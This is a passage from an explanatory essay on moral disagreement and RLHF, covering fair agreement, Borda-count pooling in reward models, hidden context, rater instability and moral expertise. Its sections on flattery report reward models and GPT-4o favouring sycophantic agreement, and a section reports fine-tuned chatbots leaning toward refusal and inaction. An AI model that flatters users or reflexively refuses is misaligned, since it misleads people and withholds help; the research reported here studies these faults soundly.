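Their method also requires the part of a program that makes ethically relevant decisions to consist of explicit action plans, which today's chatbots trained with RLHF don't contain. Kim and colleagues point out that researchers can sometimes extract rules that approximate what a learned system does, and could then test those rules. But for a chatbot that answers almost any request, the list of rules would be very long and would still only approximate the chatbot's behaviour.

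## The reply that seeks fair agreement instead of moral truth

Somebody has to choose which principles a developer adds to a learned reward, and people disagree about which are correct. A developer who can't settle that disagreement could still look for a way to choose that is fair to the people affected. On this view, the daughter and her father have a claim to be heard because they must live with what the chatbot does, whether or not they are good judges of right and wrong. The bridge premise is that the chatbot ought to follow standards the people affected have agreed to, or would agree to, under fair conditions.

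### Witnesses and voters

Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, compares moral disagreement with two simpler kinds, disagreement about facts and disagreement about preferences. If Alice thinks the cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed, an AI system deciding for them should treat their opinions as evidence about whether it is open. If Carla wants to ski and Dan wants to snorkel, neither is mistaken, and the system should look for a compromise. When people disagree about whether to lie to a parent with dementia, it is less obvious how the system should use their opinions.

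Robinson sorts the existing proposals into three groups. *Moral solutions* apply a moral theory or principle and largely ignore people's opinions. *Epistemic solutions* treat those opinions as evidence of the moral truth. *Compromise solutions* combine the opinions in a way that aims to be fair or acceptable to everyone.

The choice between an epistemic solution and a compromise can change the chatbot's answer. Of the original 100 raters, 73 preferred the invitation to talk, so a majority vote selects it. But suppose a developer takes the split as evidence and gives the shopping story a 27% chance of being the right reply. She estimates the harm at 10 if the chatbot withholds a story the father needed, and at 2 if it supplies a wrong one. The expected harm is then 2.7 for the invitation and about 1.5 for the story, so she should choose the story even though most raters preferred the invitation.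 This reasoning follows what Robinson describes as the most popular rule for acting under moral uncertainty, which is to maximise expected moral value.

A reward model could belong to either approach, depending on whether its developers treat the raters' judgments as evidence of moral truth or as votes. Developers who want evidence need raters who know what they are talking about, while those who want votes should include everyone affected, knowledgeable or not.

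### Fair principles under disagreement

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) makes the best-known argument for seeking fair principles. Gabriel accepts the is-ought objection to learning from people's choices, but he doesn't think developers should search for the true moral theory instead. He argues that even if someone found it, reasonable people would still disagree, and building it into a powerful technology would impose it on those who reject it. He therefore wants principles that people widely regard as fair, and he considers three ways to find them.

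One way to seek fair agreement is to look for principles that people already share, even if they hold them for different reasons. Human rights are the main example, since some people support them because life is sacred and others because they promote welfare. Rights against violence have wide support but leave most questions open, while rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support. Neither kind settles whether a chatbot should help with a comforting lie. Agreement on broad principles can also hide disagreement about what they mean. A review of 84 documents on AI ethics, the largest share of them written by companies, found that they converged on values such as fairness and privacy but differed substantially over how to interpret and apply them.

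Another approach is Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own position in society or their own moral beliefs. Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe, and perhaps to benefit the worst-off most. OpenAI's contractors could ignore the father's interest in the truth when they asked which answer they would rather get. Someone behind the veil could not, because she would not know whether she would be the daughter or the father. She might still reach either conclusion, depending on whether she feared grief or deception more. Robinson classes this as a moral solution, because the result may have nothing to do with anyone's actual views. She adds that people can disagree about what the choosers would agree to, and about how much an imaginary agreement matters.

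Gabriel's remaining proposal is to combine people's views through voting and discussion. This can give the principles *legitimacy*, meaning that people have reason to accept them because they took part in endorsing them. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) follows him in favouring principles that come from fair social deliberation.

### Standards for an assistant

People may find it easier to agree on how an assistant should behave than on morality as a whole. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that agreement on the assistant's behavior is the right target, and that RLHF already aims at something like it. Raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than what they would want for themselves. Their comparisons are therefore data about how to apply a standard, which has to be justified separately.

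Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a good assistant would admit that it is unsure what the user wants, leave hard choices to the user and recognise that her values can take priority over her immediate request. It would also respect other people, and might refuse to harm them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do not offer this as a final list, because they think society has to decide collectively.

Their view is a form of *contractualism*, which bases moral or political standards on what people could agree to. They expect people to agree on standards for a role much more easily than on a single scale for ranking every outcome. Where people can't agree and an AI system affects hardly anyone but its user, each person can have a system that follows her own values. That would not help in the daughter's case, because the person who hears the story is her father.

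Zhi-Xuan and colleagues lean towards a demanding test of fairness, which requires developers to justify a standard to each person on grounds that nobody can reasonably reject. The father could object to a standard that lets chatbots help his family deceive him. His daughter could object to one that makes her tell him every day that his wife is dead. The invitation to talk avoids both objections, so a contractualist has a good argument for it if it calms him. If it doesn't, somebody must decide whose objection is more reasonable, a moral judgment much like the one the raters had to make.

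Some researchers have begun to apply this kind of test to written principles. *Beyond Preferences* (2026), a different paper with a similar title, trains a model on a constitution and also evaluates the constitution. Two of its criteria, fairness and consensus, come from Rawls's idea that a justifiable constitution must be acceptable to everyone it governs.

### Agreements that nobody has time to negotiate

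*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI systems approximate the agreement that the people involved would reach, since a chatbot can't gather them every time someone asks for advice. The system would put more effort into this when more is at stake. It could apply a rule to a routine request. For a harder one, it could work out what would happen if everyone acted the same way, or simulate a negotiation between the people affected. For something new and important, it could involve actual people.

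Levine and colleagues offer one way to make this precise. Let Δu be how much better off a person is under an arrangement than without any agreement. The ideal arrangement maximises the product of everyone's gains, a solution to bargaining problems named after the mathematician John Nash. The system then picks the method with the highest expected value of

(Δu₁ × Δu₂ × … × Δuₙ) − cost of using the method

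A simulated negotiation is worthwhile if what the system learns from it is expected to raise the product by more than the simulation costs.

Suppose the invitation to talk would leave the daughter 2 points better off than no help at all, and her father 3 points better off. The product of their gains is 6. The shopping story would give her 4 points and him 1, for a product of 4. Both replies total 5 points, but the invitation has the higher product because it divides them more evenly.

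The result also depends on what happens without an agreement. If the father would be 5 points worse off with no help, his gains rise to 8 from the invitation and 6 from the story. The products are now 16 and 24, so the story wins. Although each reply would affect him exactly as before, he gets the one that is worse for him because he has more to lose if the negotiation fails. An agreement between people with unequal fallbacks is not obviously fair, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that even a standard based on mutual benefit requires a fair starting position.

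Levine and colleagues class RLHF as a low-effort approximation of fair agreement because it reuses past judgments on similar cases. A judge who follows precedent also reuses past judgments, but those carry authority because the earlier courts heard both sides. No one heard the father's side before the raters chose, so their comparisons lack that authority.

### How a pooled reward model counts votes

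If raters are voters, the method of counting their votes matters. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a single reward model fitted to many people's comparisons ranks answers by a voting rule called the *Borda count*. An answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, a model that can assign any scores, and an equal chance of each pair of answers being compared.

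For example, suppose a new group of 100 raters sees three replies: the invitation to talk, the shopping story, and a story in which the mother is spending a week with a friend. Everyone thinks the week away is a worse lie than the shopping trip, because the father would miss her for longer. Sixty raters rank the invitation first, then shopping, then the week away. The other 40 rank shopping first, then the week away, then the invitation. The table shows how many raters prefer the reply in each row to the reply in each column.

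| | Invitation | Shopping | Week away | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invitation | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Shopping | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Week away | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The shopping story has the highest Borda count, although 60 of the 100 raters prefer the invitation to it. Fitting the standard formula to these figures gives the story a score about 0.3 points higher than the invitation's. The model therefore predicts that 58% of raters would choose the story over the invitation, but only 40% would. With a penalty weight of 0.1 and a starting model that is equally likely to give each reply, the trained policy gives the shopping story about 95% of the time.

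Without the week away, the invitation would have won by 60 to 40. Adding the week away, which everyone considers worse than the shopping story, gave the shopping story 100 more wins and put it ahead. With the original majority of 73, the invitation would still win after one such addition but lose after two. After two, the invitation's Borda count is still 73%, while the shopping story's is the average of 27%, 100% and 100%, or about 76%.

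The list of answers usually comes from the starting model, so a model that tends to lie could affect the outcome before anyone votes. Real comparisons don't meet the conditions of the proof exactly, and a network that learns from many prompts may reduce some of these effects. But a developer who wants the majority's choice can't assume that pooling the comparisons will produce it.

Social choice theorists, who study how to combine individual views into a collective decision, have long objected that under the Borda count a third option can determine which of two others wins. The method also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60 supporters of the invitation pretended to prefer the week away to the shopping trip, the shopping story's Borda count would fall to 40% and the invitation would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters in RLHF have the same incentive,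 at least if they care how the model turns out.

Every other rule has such problems too. Majority votes between pairs can form a cycle, as they did with the invitation, the story and the refusal to help. Gabriel cites results by Kenneth Arrow and others, which show that every rule for consistently ranking options from individual rankings violates some very mild condition. The Borda count can, however, favour a compromise that nearly everyone finds tolerable over an answer that 51 people love and 49 hate, and a developer could reasonably choose it for that reason. But most developers who pool comparisons have probably never considered which voting rule they are using.

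### Recording who disagrees

No voting rule can use information that the data leave out. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. A comparison doesn't record the user's income or how much the answer matters to her, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This helps the majority slightly and seriously harms students who need the grant. Similarly, a pooled reward model has no information showing that all 27 raters who chose the shopping story were carers.

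Siththaranjan and colleagues call such missing information *hidden context*. They propose estimating a range of possible scores for each answer instead of one score. Developers can then treat a wide range as a sign that something unrecorded is dividing the raters. They tested this on Anthropic's data, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. Without labels showing which comparisons were which, the method identified answers on which the two aims conflicted. When the team marked down answers with uncertain scores, the model was much less likely to prefer a harmful answer when the prompt was a jailbreak, meaning one designed to get around a chatbot's safety training.

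A wide range of scores shows that raters disagree but not whose view should prevail. Caution works well when the disagreement is about a harmful request. In the daughter's case, caution might only make the chatbot avoid the story and any other reply that divides people, including the reply her father needs.

Developers who know more about their raters could fit a separate reward model to each group. One model would predict that carers prefer the shopping story, and another that everyone else prefers the invitation. The carers' view would no longer be lost in the total, but the developers would have to decide how much weight to give each model. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss several answers. Developers could select raters from the people a harm would affect most, give all the weight to whoever objects most strongly, or give some people a veto. Writers might be entitled to forbid a chatbot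 that copies their published stories, for instance, even if most users would enjoy it. Each procedure may be fairer than simple pooling, but someone has to argue for it on moral grounds.

### Whether public input makes the result legitimate

In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov examine crowdsourced moral judgments, RLHF and constitutional AI. According to a summary by their research group, MINT, they conclude that when reasonable people disagree, none of these methods gives enough reason to believe that a controversial answer is right, or makes that answer politically legitimate.

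Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, reply that this criticism confuses the problem of getting standards into a machine, which RLHF addresses, with the problem of who should choose them, which it leaves open. Either a panel of ethicists or the public could decide what the raters should look for. They are right, so RLHF isn't undemocratic in itself. But it isn't neutral either, because even if the public had voted on the raters and their instructions, pooling the comparisons would add a Borda count that the public had never chosen.

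Steingrüber and Baum then ask why the public should decide at all. One possible reason is that people know best what is good for them, and another is that large groups judge more accurately than experts, but defenders of either claim would have to show that it holds for AI. A third is that people who set an AI system's standards without public consent coerce its users. An assistant that refuses to buy meat, for example, holds its users to a rule they may not accept.

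For this second argument to favour democracy over experts, its defenders must establish four things:

- An AI system's standards can coerce its users.
- Such coercion would be unjustified.
- A democratic procedure would justify it.
- Experts have no other way to prevent or justify it.

Steingrüber and Baum see problems with all four. The assistant coerces nobody if its users can easily buy meat elsewhere, so it may be enough to prevent any one system from becoming unavoidable. Experts could do that as well as voters. And if people accept only what everyone can agree on, the resulting standards may be too weak to regulate the system. They conclude that neither experts nor the public may be enough alone, and suggest combining the two, with safeguards against monopoly.

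The argument from coercion is weak in the daughter's case. If the chatbot refuses to write the shopping story, she can make it up herself in a few seconds. Her father has more to complain about if the chatbot writes it, since he can't switch to a different chatbot or even know that one was involved. A theory of legitimacy that covers only users leaves him out.

### What fairness can't settle

A fair procedure can also produce a wrong result. Pennsylvania's constitutional convention followed a recognised procedure when it voted to deny Black men the vote. A defender of fair agreement can reply that such a procedure is fair only if the people who stand to lose take part on equal terms. This is a good reply, but even a vote that included everybody could go against a minority. Rights that no vote can remove would protect the minority, but they would also limit the procedure with a moral principle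 that did not come from it.

Some of those affected by an agreement can't take part in making it. Gabriel mentions animals and people not yet born, whose interests an AI system could respect if its principles included them. The father could have said years ago how he wanted his family to treat him, but he can't negotiate today. Someone must speak for him, and the daughter has her own interest in the outcome. Gabriel also warns that whole societies have accepted serious injustices, so it would be a mistake to tie AI too closely to present morality. A fair agreement reached today would need a way for people to reopen it.

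The word "fair" is normative. Equal votes, freedom from pressure and the inclusion of everyone affected are moral requirements, and Steingrüber and Baum point out that some people might reasonably reject them. If only a fair procedure can justify a standard, the standards that define that procedure would need another fair procedure to justify them. Fair agreement therefore still needs a bridge premise, though it may supply a better one, since people who disagree about comforting lies can still agree that everyone's interests should be considered.

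Robinson notes that people may disagree about whether to use a vote, a principle or a weighing of evidence, and then about how to resolve that disagreement. Because designers have to start with some method, she recommends the one with the least *moral risk*, which depends on how likely a moral error is and how bad it would be. The least risky method can vary from case to case with the quality of the information. A vote might well be safer than one philosopher's principle if the voters had heard from carers and from patients in the early stages of dementia, but it might not be if they were contractors who had read only the daughter's message.

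## Whether raters' comparisons record moral judgments

A contractor who has read only the daughter's message can still form an honest view of which reply is morally better, but she may choose a reply without considering that question. This matters to anyone who treats raters' choices as evidence of what is right, or as a guide to what suitable judges would approve. If the raters were only reporting which reply they liked, their choices would not support either use. Only the premise that machines should do what people prefer would be unaffected.

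Suppose five raters all reject the shopping story in favor of the invitation to talk, so the reward model receives five identical comparisons. One rater likes how the invitation is written. Another thinks it is more useful, because the daughter can say it every day without keeping a story straight. A third finds it warm. A fourth follows instructions to put truthfulness first, although she would have told the story herself. Only the fifth thinks that deceiving the father would wrong him.

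These motives lead to different choices when the replies or the instructions change. If someone rewrites the shopping story to be warmer than the invitation, the third rater will probably switch and the fifth won't. If the developer drops the instruction about truthfulness, the fourth will switch. Researchers can therefore learn something about what comparisons record from which features of an answer sway the raters. Much of their work so far concerns whether the answer agrees with the user.

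### Flattery

In AI research, *sycophancy* means that a model seeks approval in unwanted ways, such as by agreeing with a user's mistake. To look for its source, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analyzed 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness data that Bai and colleagues had collected. They used GPT-4 to describe each pair of answers by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which was closer to the user's beliefs. A simple statistical model based on these features correctly predicted the raters' choices in about 71% of new comparisons, nearly as often as a large reward model trained on the same data.

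Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of a rater's choice. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed that likelihood by more than about six percentage points, so these raters were responding to many things at once.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. This figure overstates the problem, because a reader could reasonably find a correction without an explanation less useful. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the flattering answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it lost 45% of the time. The researchers had picked each flattering answer from 4,096 attempts, so a typical one would probably score lower.

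Crowdworkers who compared the same answers mostly preferred the explained correction too, though less reliably for harder misconceptions. They couldn't look anything up, so some of them probably believed the false answer. A rater who chose it for that reason made a factual mistake rather than rewarding flattery, but her recorded comparison would be the same in either case.

Users' ratings may be further from moral judgment than those of hired raters, because the users are the ones being flattered. A user's approval of a reply that praises her plan is poor evidence that the plan is good. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. The company later said that, among other changes, it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that it believed the changes had weakened the main reward, which had been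 limiting flattery.

More recent measurements suggest that the preference for agreement is usually small and depends on who is choosing. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user is often the right thing to do, so they had a language model judge both how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table gives their results for three sets of comparisons, as the percentage of pairs in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one minus the percentage in which it was the less agreeable one.

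| Comparisons | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Contested moral claims | Invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Bai and colleagues' data) | Crowdworkers picking the more helpful answer, as if the request were their own | +10.6 | +14.5 | +14.7 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Members of the public voting between answers on an open website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +19.6 | +23.4 |
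| Community Alignment | People in five countries, in a project to study diverse values | +1.5 | +4.1 | +3.3 | −2.3 |

Suppose a man writes that he owes his sick mother nothing because she forgets his visits. If that counts as an invalid moral claim, an answer telling him he is right would tend to do well in Chatbot Arena and slightly badly in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Arena voters may pick the answer they personally prefer, while Community Alignment may have led people to think more about values. That is plausible, but the three datasets also differ in their prompts, answers and raters, which may explain the results instead.

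The last column also depends on which moral claims a language model classifies as invalid. The model's final labels for whether an answer agreed inappropriately matched the majority view of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 examples. But a voter who sincerely disagrees with the model's classification of a claim about what the man owes his mother will still appear to prefer flattery.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also cite Cheng and colleagues, who found that preferred answers in four datasets were slightly more flattering than rejected ones. Even a slight preference can matter after training. If 55% of raters choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers, that answer's score is 0.2 higher. With a penalty weight of 0.1 and a starting model that is equally likely to give either answer, the trained policy gives the agreeable one 88% of the time.

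However, a chatbot's flattery does not prove that its raters rewarded flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a description of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points, averaged over 14 models. They also trained a small model with an AI judge, using grading criteria based on values they thought likely to encourage flattery, such as empathy and supportiveness. Criteria that emphasised these values produced about three percentage points more inappropriate agreement than criteria that suppressed them. An AI judge that grades empathy can therefore reward agreement, and a human rater who likes a warm tone might do the same.

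### Biases that fine-tuning may add

People often judge harm caused by acting more harshly than the same harm caused by doing nothing, a tendency psychologists call *omission bias*. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that the bias was stronger in four chatbots than in people. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, reports that in their first study they gave 285 Americans and the chatbots 13 moral dilemmas and nine problems in which self-interest conflicted with the good of a group.

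One question about helping others concerned a person who hates a job that benefits many people. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option in such questions about half the time, whether it meant acting or doing nothing. The chatbots also chose it about half the time when it meant acting, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing.

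The chatbots also tended to answer "no" however the researchers phrased the question. On everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, reversing the question changed people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average and the chatbots' by 9.8 to 33.7. The daughter might ask a chatbot whether she should correct her father when he talks as if his wife were alive, and later ask whether she should let him go on believing it. If it answers "no" both times, she can't use its answers as a moral judgment.

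To find out where these biases came from, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Meta's model Llama 3.1. One had only its original training on text, and the other two were trained further, one as a chatbot and one, called Centaur, on data from psychology experiments. Dolan reports that the chatbot version showed both biases strongly and the other two did not. If chatbot training had only passed on people's moral judgments, it should not have added a bias toward answering no that people hardly have. It must also have rewarded something else, perhaps caution.

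This doesn't show that raters' comparisons were responsible. Developers also train chatbots to imitate written answers and to refuse dangerous requests, and the study compared the effects of the whole process in one family of models. The models date from 2024. Such tests are also sensitive to small changes in presentation. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' moral answers could change when researchers relabelled "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". Cheung and colleagues deliberately varied the wording, which makes their findings more trustworthy than those from a single questionnaire, but the exact percentages may not hold for other wordings.

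### A driving agent that never swerved left

Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, did ask raters an openly moral question. The team wrote 200 scenarios in which a self-driving car can't avoid a collision and must stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. Two people from a college population, neither of whom had studied ethical theory, saw pairs of outcomes and chose the more ethically appropriate one. The team then fitted a reward model to these choices and used it as the main part of the reward for a driving agent.

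Mbrice and colleagues tested whether the agent would learn the utilitarian answer, which was to hit as few pedestrians as possible. It gave that answer in 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5%). An agent trained without human feedback reached a peak accuracy of 90.3%. They conclude that the raters had rewarded self-sacrifice over saving the most people, and that the agent had learned "human ethics as humans practice it".

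If they are right, these comparisons did record moral judgments, and only a utilitarian would call the result a failure. But the agent never swerved left, although that was the utilitarian answer in half of the 200 scenarios, so an agent that always swerved left would have done better, at about 50%. Neither admiration for self-sacrifice nor reluctance to act would explain why it sometimes swerved right but never left, unless the options on the left differed in some other way. A fault in training is at least as likely an explanation. Mbrice and colleagues report that the reward model overfitted, meaning that it learned accidental features of its small dataset.

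The comparison with 90.3% is also uneven, because that figure is the highest point on a training curve. It can't be a score on the 40 test scenarios, where 36 correct answers would be 90% and 37 would be 92.5%.

In the team's main control, the right answer was always to stay on course. The agent learned this, but a program could do so by giving the same answer every time, so the control doesn't show that the method can teach an agent to choose among three actions. A better control would use artificial comparisons that always favoured the utilitarian answer. If the agent still never swerved left, the fault would lie in the training, not the raters. The team could also count how often the raters preferred self-sacrifice when another action would have saved more people.

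### People who change their answers

A rater who sincerely answers a moral question today may answer it differently tomorrow. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, measured how often this happens. They asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, six of which appeared in every session with the patients and their details reordered. The researchers analysed the answers of 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second.

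When nearly everyone agreed about a pair, people almost never changed their minds. On the three pairs that divided people in the second study, they departed from their usual answer between 12% and 14% of the time. If each answer is independent of the last, someone who sees one of these pairs twice will give two different answers about one time in five. Only five of the 52 people were perfectly consistent on all six pairs. Boerstler and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which 8% to 20% of people changed their answer to dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others.

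Carelessness doesn't seem to explain why people changed their answers. They took longer over their unusual answers than their usual ones, and they rarely used a button that let them go back and correct a choice. They changed their answers most when the two patients were nearly equal by the standards their other choices implied. So these were probably real moral judgments about close cases. The comparisons still have some value as evidence, but this instability limits how much a developer can learn from one rater's single answer to a hard question. For most of its comparisons, OpenAI collected only one answer from one rater.

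### Raters who settle an open question

Some close choices may not report a moral view. The philosopher L. A. Paul raised a question about the experiment in which raters taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, and the discussion that followed distinguished two situations that look the same in the data. In the first, there is a right answer and the rater recognises it, as most people can recognise a backflip. In the second, several answers are acceptable, and the rater makes one of them the answer by choosing it.

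A rater might think that a loving daughter could give either reply to her father. If the rater has to choose and picks the invitation, she does so without having already judged it better. Training on such choices may still lead a chatbot to give the invitation almost every time. People who were happy with either reply might object to a chatbot that gives nearly everyone the same one.

A defender of RLHF can reply that raters could also reward a chatbot for asking the user when it is unsure. That would suit the daughter, who knows her father and could decide for herself. But the chatbot would have to recognise which questions are open, and forced-choice data contains no examples labelled as open. Separate buttons for "both are acceptable" and "I don't know which is right" could let raters record which they mean.

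### Values from before the comparisons

Even if every rater recorded a moral judgment, a reward model's scores would also depend on what its underlying language model had already learned from a huge amount of text. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten reward models built from either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

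The Gemma-based models tended to favour words about relationships, such as "love", and the Llama-based models gave higher scores to words about individual freedom and achievement. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, one reward model's top answer was "Love" and another's was "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using identical comparisons and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the difference between the Llama and Gemma models narrowed at first but levelled off about a third of the way through training. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons to bring the two close together, and both still differed from reward models built from Qwen, Alibaba's model family.

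Raters' comparisons rarely bear on whether love matters more than freedom, so it isn't surprising that a reward model keeps many of the values it started with. Those values come from human writing and may be good, but the raters never judged them. One-word answers are also very different from advice to a daughter about her father. Christian and colleagues cite preliminary evidence of the same pattern in longer answers, but a model that scores "freedom" highly might still recommend the shopping story.

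### Better questions for raters

Defenders of learning from raters can blame many of these problems on the questions that developers ask. The remedy would be to ask raters a moral question instead of asking which answer is more helpful, and to give them time to think about it.

Raters in Glaese and colleagues' study agreed with each other more when they judged one specific rule than when they judged harm in general. PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* describes experiments in which people told to think about their reasons gave answers more sensitive to moral norms. The extra time they spent did not consistently explain the effect, so a developer may need to ask raters for reasons, not just slow them down.

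Sharma and colleagues tried something similar on the reward model. They added an exchange before the answer to be scored, in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. The reward model then favoured flattery less, so it had already learned something about truth that the usual wording did not lead it to use. But it still did much worse than a perfect judge of truth would have. The test changed the reward model's input, not what the raters were asked, so it only indirectly supports giving raters better instructions.

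Raters' comparisons record moral judgments only if the instructions leave those judgments to the raters. Raters who are asked "Which reply treats everyone involved better?" have to make a moral judgment themselves. If they are told "Prefer the more truthful reply", their comparisons mostly show whether they follow instructions.

None of these studies asked people different questions about the same pairs of answers, which would be the most direct way to find out whether their comparisons record moral judgments. A developer could randomly assign raters to three groups and ask one which reply they like more, another which is more useful to the daughter, and the third which is morally better. A fourth group could answer the moral question with an added instruction to put truthfulness first. Every group should see some pairs in which the shopping story is the warmer reply and some in which the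 invitation is, and should judge the same pairs again a week later. With 500 raters in each group, the developer would usually detect a difference between groups as small as 73% versus 63%.

If the groups make nearly the same choices on morally difficult requests, ordinary comparisons are a reasonable substitute for moral judgments. But if the raters who say what they like choose the warmer reply, while those who answer the moral question mostly stay with the invitation, developers who want evidence about right and wrong would have to collect moral judgments separately. Ordinary comparisons wouldn't show them which raters were judging morally. They should also fit reward models to both kinds of answer, from more than one starting model, to check that the difference also appears in the scores.

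## Whether ethicists are better raters than the crowd

A developer who wants moral judgments must decide whose to collect. For the daughter's request, the developer could pay a hundred online workers to compare the two replies, or spend the same money on a few moral philosophers. MedEthEx and GenEth relied on ethicists, while the early RLHF projects hired contractors and crowdworkers.

### The case for moral expertise

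The best-known defence of moral expertise is Peter Singer's 1972 article *Moral Experts*. Leading philosophers of the time denied that they were experts on right and wrong, because they had no information that the public lacked. Singer replied that moral expertise doesn't depend on such information. He argued that moral philosophers have practice in spotting bad arguments, understand moral concepts, and have time to gather facts and think about them, so they should reach sound conclusions more often than people without these advantages.

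An ethicist would bring some of these advantages to the daughter's request. She would probably know the arguments about deceiving patients and many comparable cases. She might ask whether the shopping story would still be acceptable if the father remembered it until the next morning, and she would probably notice if her answer contradicted what she had said about another patient. A crowdworker paid per comparison has little reason to do any of this.

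Singer's argument works better for reasoning from moral premises than for choosing them. An ethicist can show the daughter that two of her beliefs conflict, but skill in argument won't always help either of them decide which belief to give up.

### Doubts about moral expertise

In a story Hume retells, two men who tasted leather and iron in a wine were proved right when the barrel was emptied and a key on a leather thong was found at the bottom. Ethicists have no such independent check on their judgment, so it is hard to tell whether years of practice have improved it. Colleagues will criticise an ethicist's arguments, but may not notice mistakes they also make.

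In *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts*, Archard (2011) rejects several common arguments against moral expertise, including that philosophers disagree sharply and that nobody has a clear way to identify the experts. His own objection is that moral theories ultimately rest on common-sense morality, the basic rules that ordinary people already know and live by, though philosophers may be better at developing those rules into a full set of judgments. He also argues, on grounds of autonomy and democracy, that philosophers shouldn't want other people to defer to them.

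Deferring to an expert seems worse in ethics than elsewhere. Most people take the dose a pharmacist recommends without understanding the chemistry. If the daughter tells her father the story only because an ethicist approved it, she may be doing the right thing, but she couldn't explain why to her brother. This is a reason for a chatbot to give her the considerations as well as a verdict. It applies whoever the raters were, so it doesn't favour the crowd over ethicists.

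Schuster and Kilov, of the research group MINT, point out that MedEthEx needs one definite answer for each training case, so it can't learn from two ethicists who disagree about a case. A reward model can learn from both, but its scores will then depend on which ethicists the developer hired.

### Experiments on philosophers' judgments

Psychologists can at least test whether irrelevant details change ethicists' verdicts. Many experiments have found that such details change ordinary people's verdicts. Some philosophers answer with the *expertise defence*, which holds that professional philosophers' intuitions are more trustworthy. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich note that this defence works only if philosophers' intuitions differ from other people's and irrelevant factors are less likely to influence them.

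Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested the second requirement. They gave pairs of hypothetical cases in different orders to professional philosophers, academics in other fields, and people outside universities. The cases concerned three much-discussed questions:

- whether it is worse to harm someone as a means to an end than as a side effect
- whether it is worse to cause harm than to allow it
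- whether a careless person deserves more blame if her carelessness happens to hurt someone

The order of the cases affected all three groups to a similar extent. It also substantially influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. The second result is more worrying for a developer. She can cancel out much of the effect on individual comparisons by showing them to different raters in different orders, but she can't do this if she asks one ethicist to write the chatbot's principles.

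A second study by the same researchers, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (2015), compared philosophers with other academics on trolley cases and a version of a well-known problem about a disease that threatens 600 people. In the standard form, one programme will save 200 people for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Other participants read instead that 400 people will die under the first programme. The outcomes are identical, but people tend to prefer the certain option when the description mentions lives saved and the gamble when it mentions deaths.

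The philosophers were as susceptible as the other academics to the wording and the order. Making participants wait and encouraging them to consider different versions of the case did not reduce either effect. The effects were also no smaller among people who said they already had a stable opinion or were experts on the issues in question.

Irrelevant alternatives can also change people's judgments. Wiegmann, Horvath and Meyer studied this in *Intuitive Expertise and Irrelevant Options* (2020), using the pushing version of the trolley problem. Most moral philosophers, like most lay people, think that pushing is wrong. Adding irrelevant options raised participants' ratings of pushing overall. A third reply could therefore change both what raters think of the other two and how the Borda count adds up their choices.

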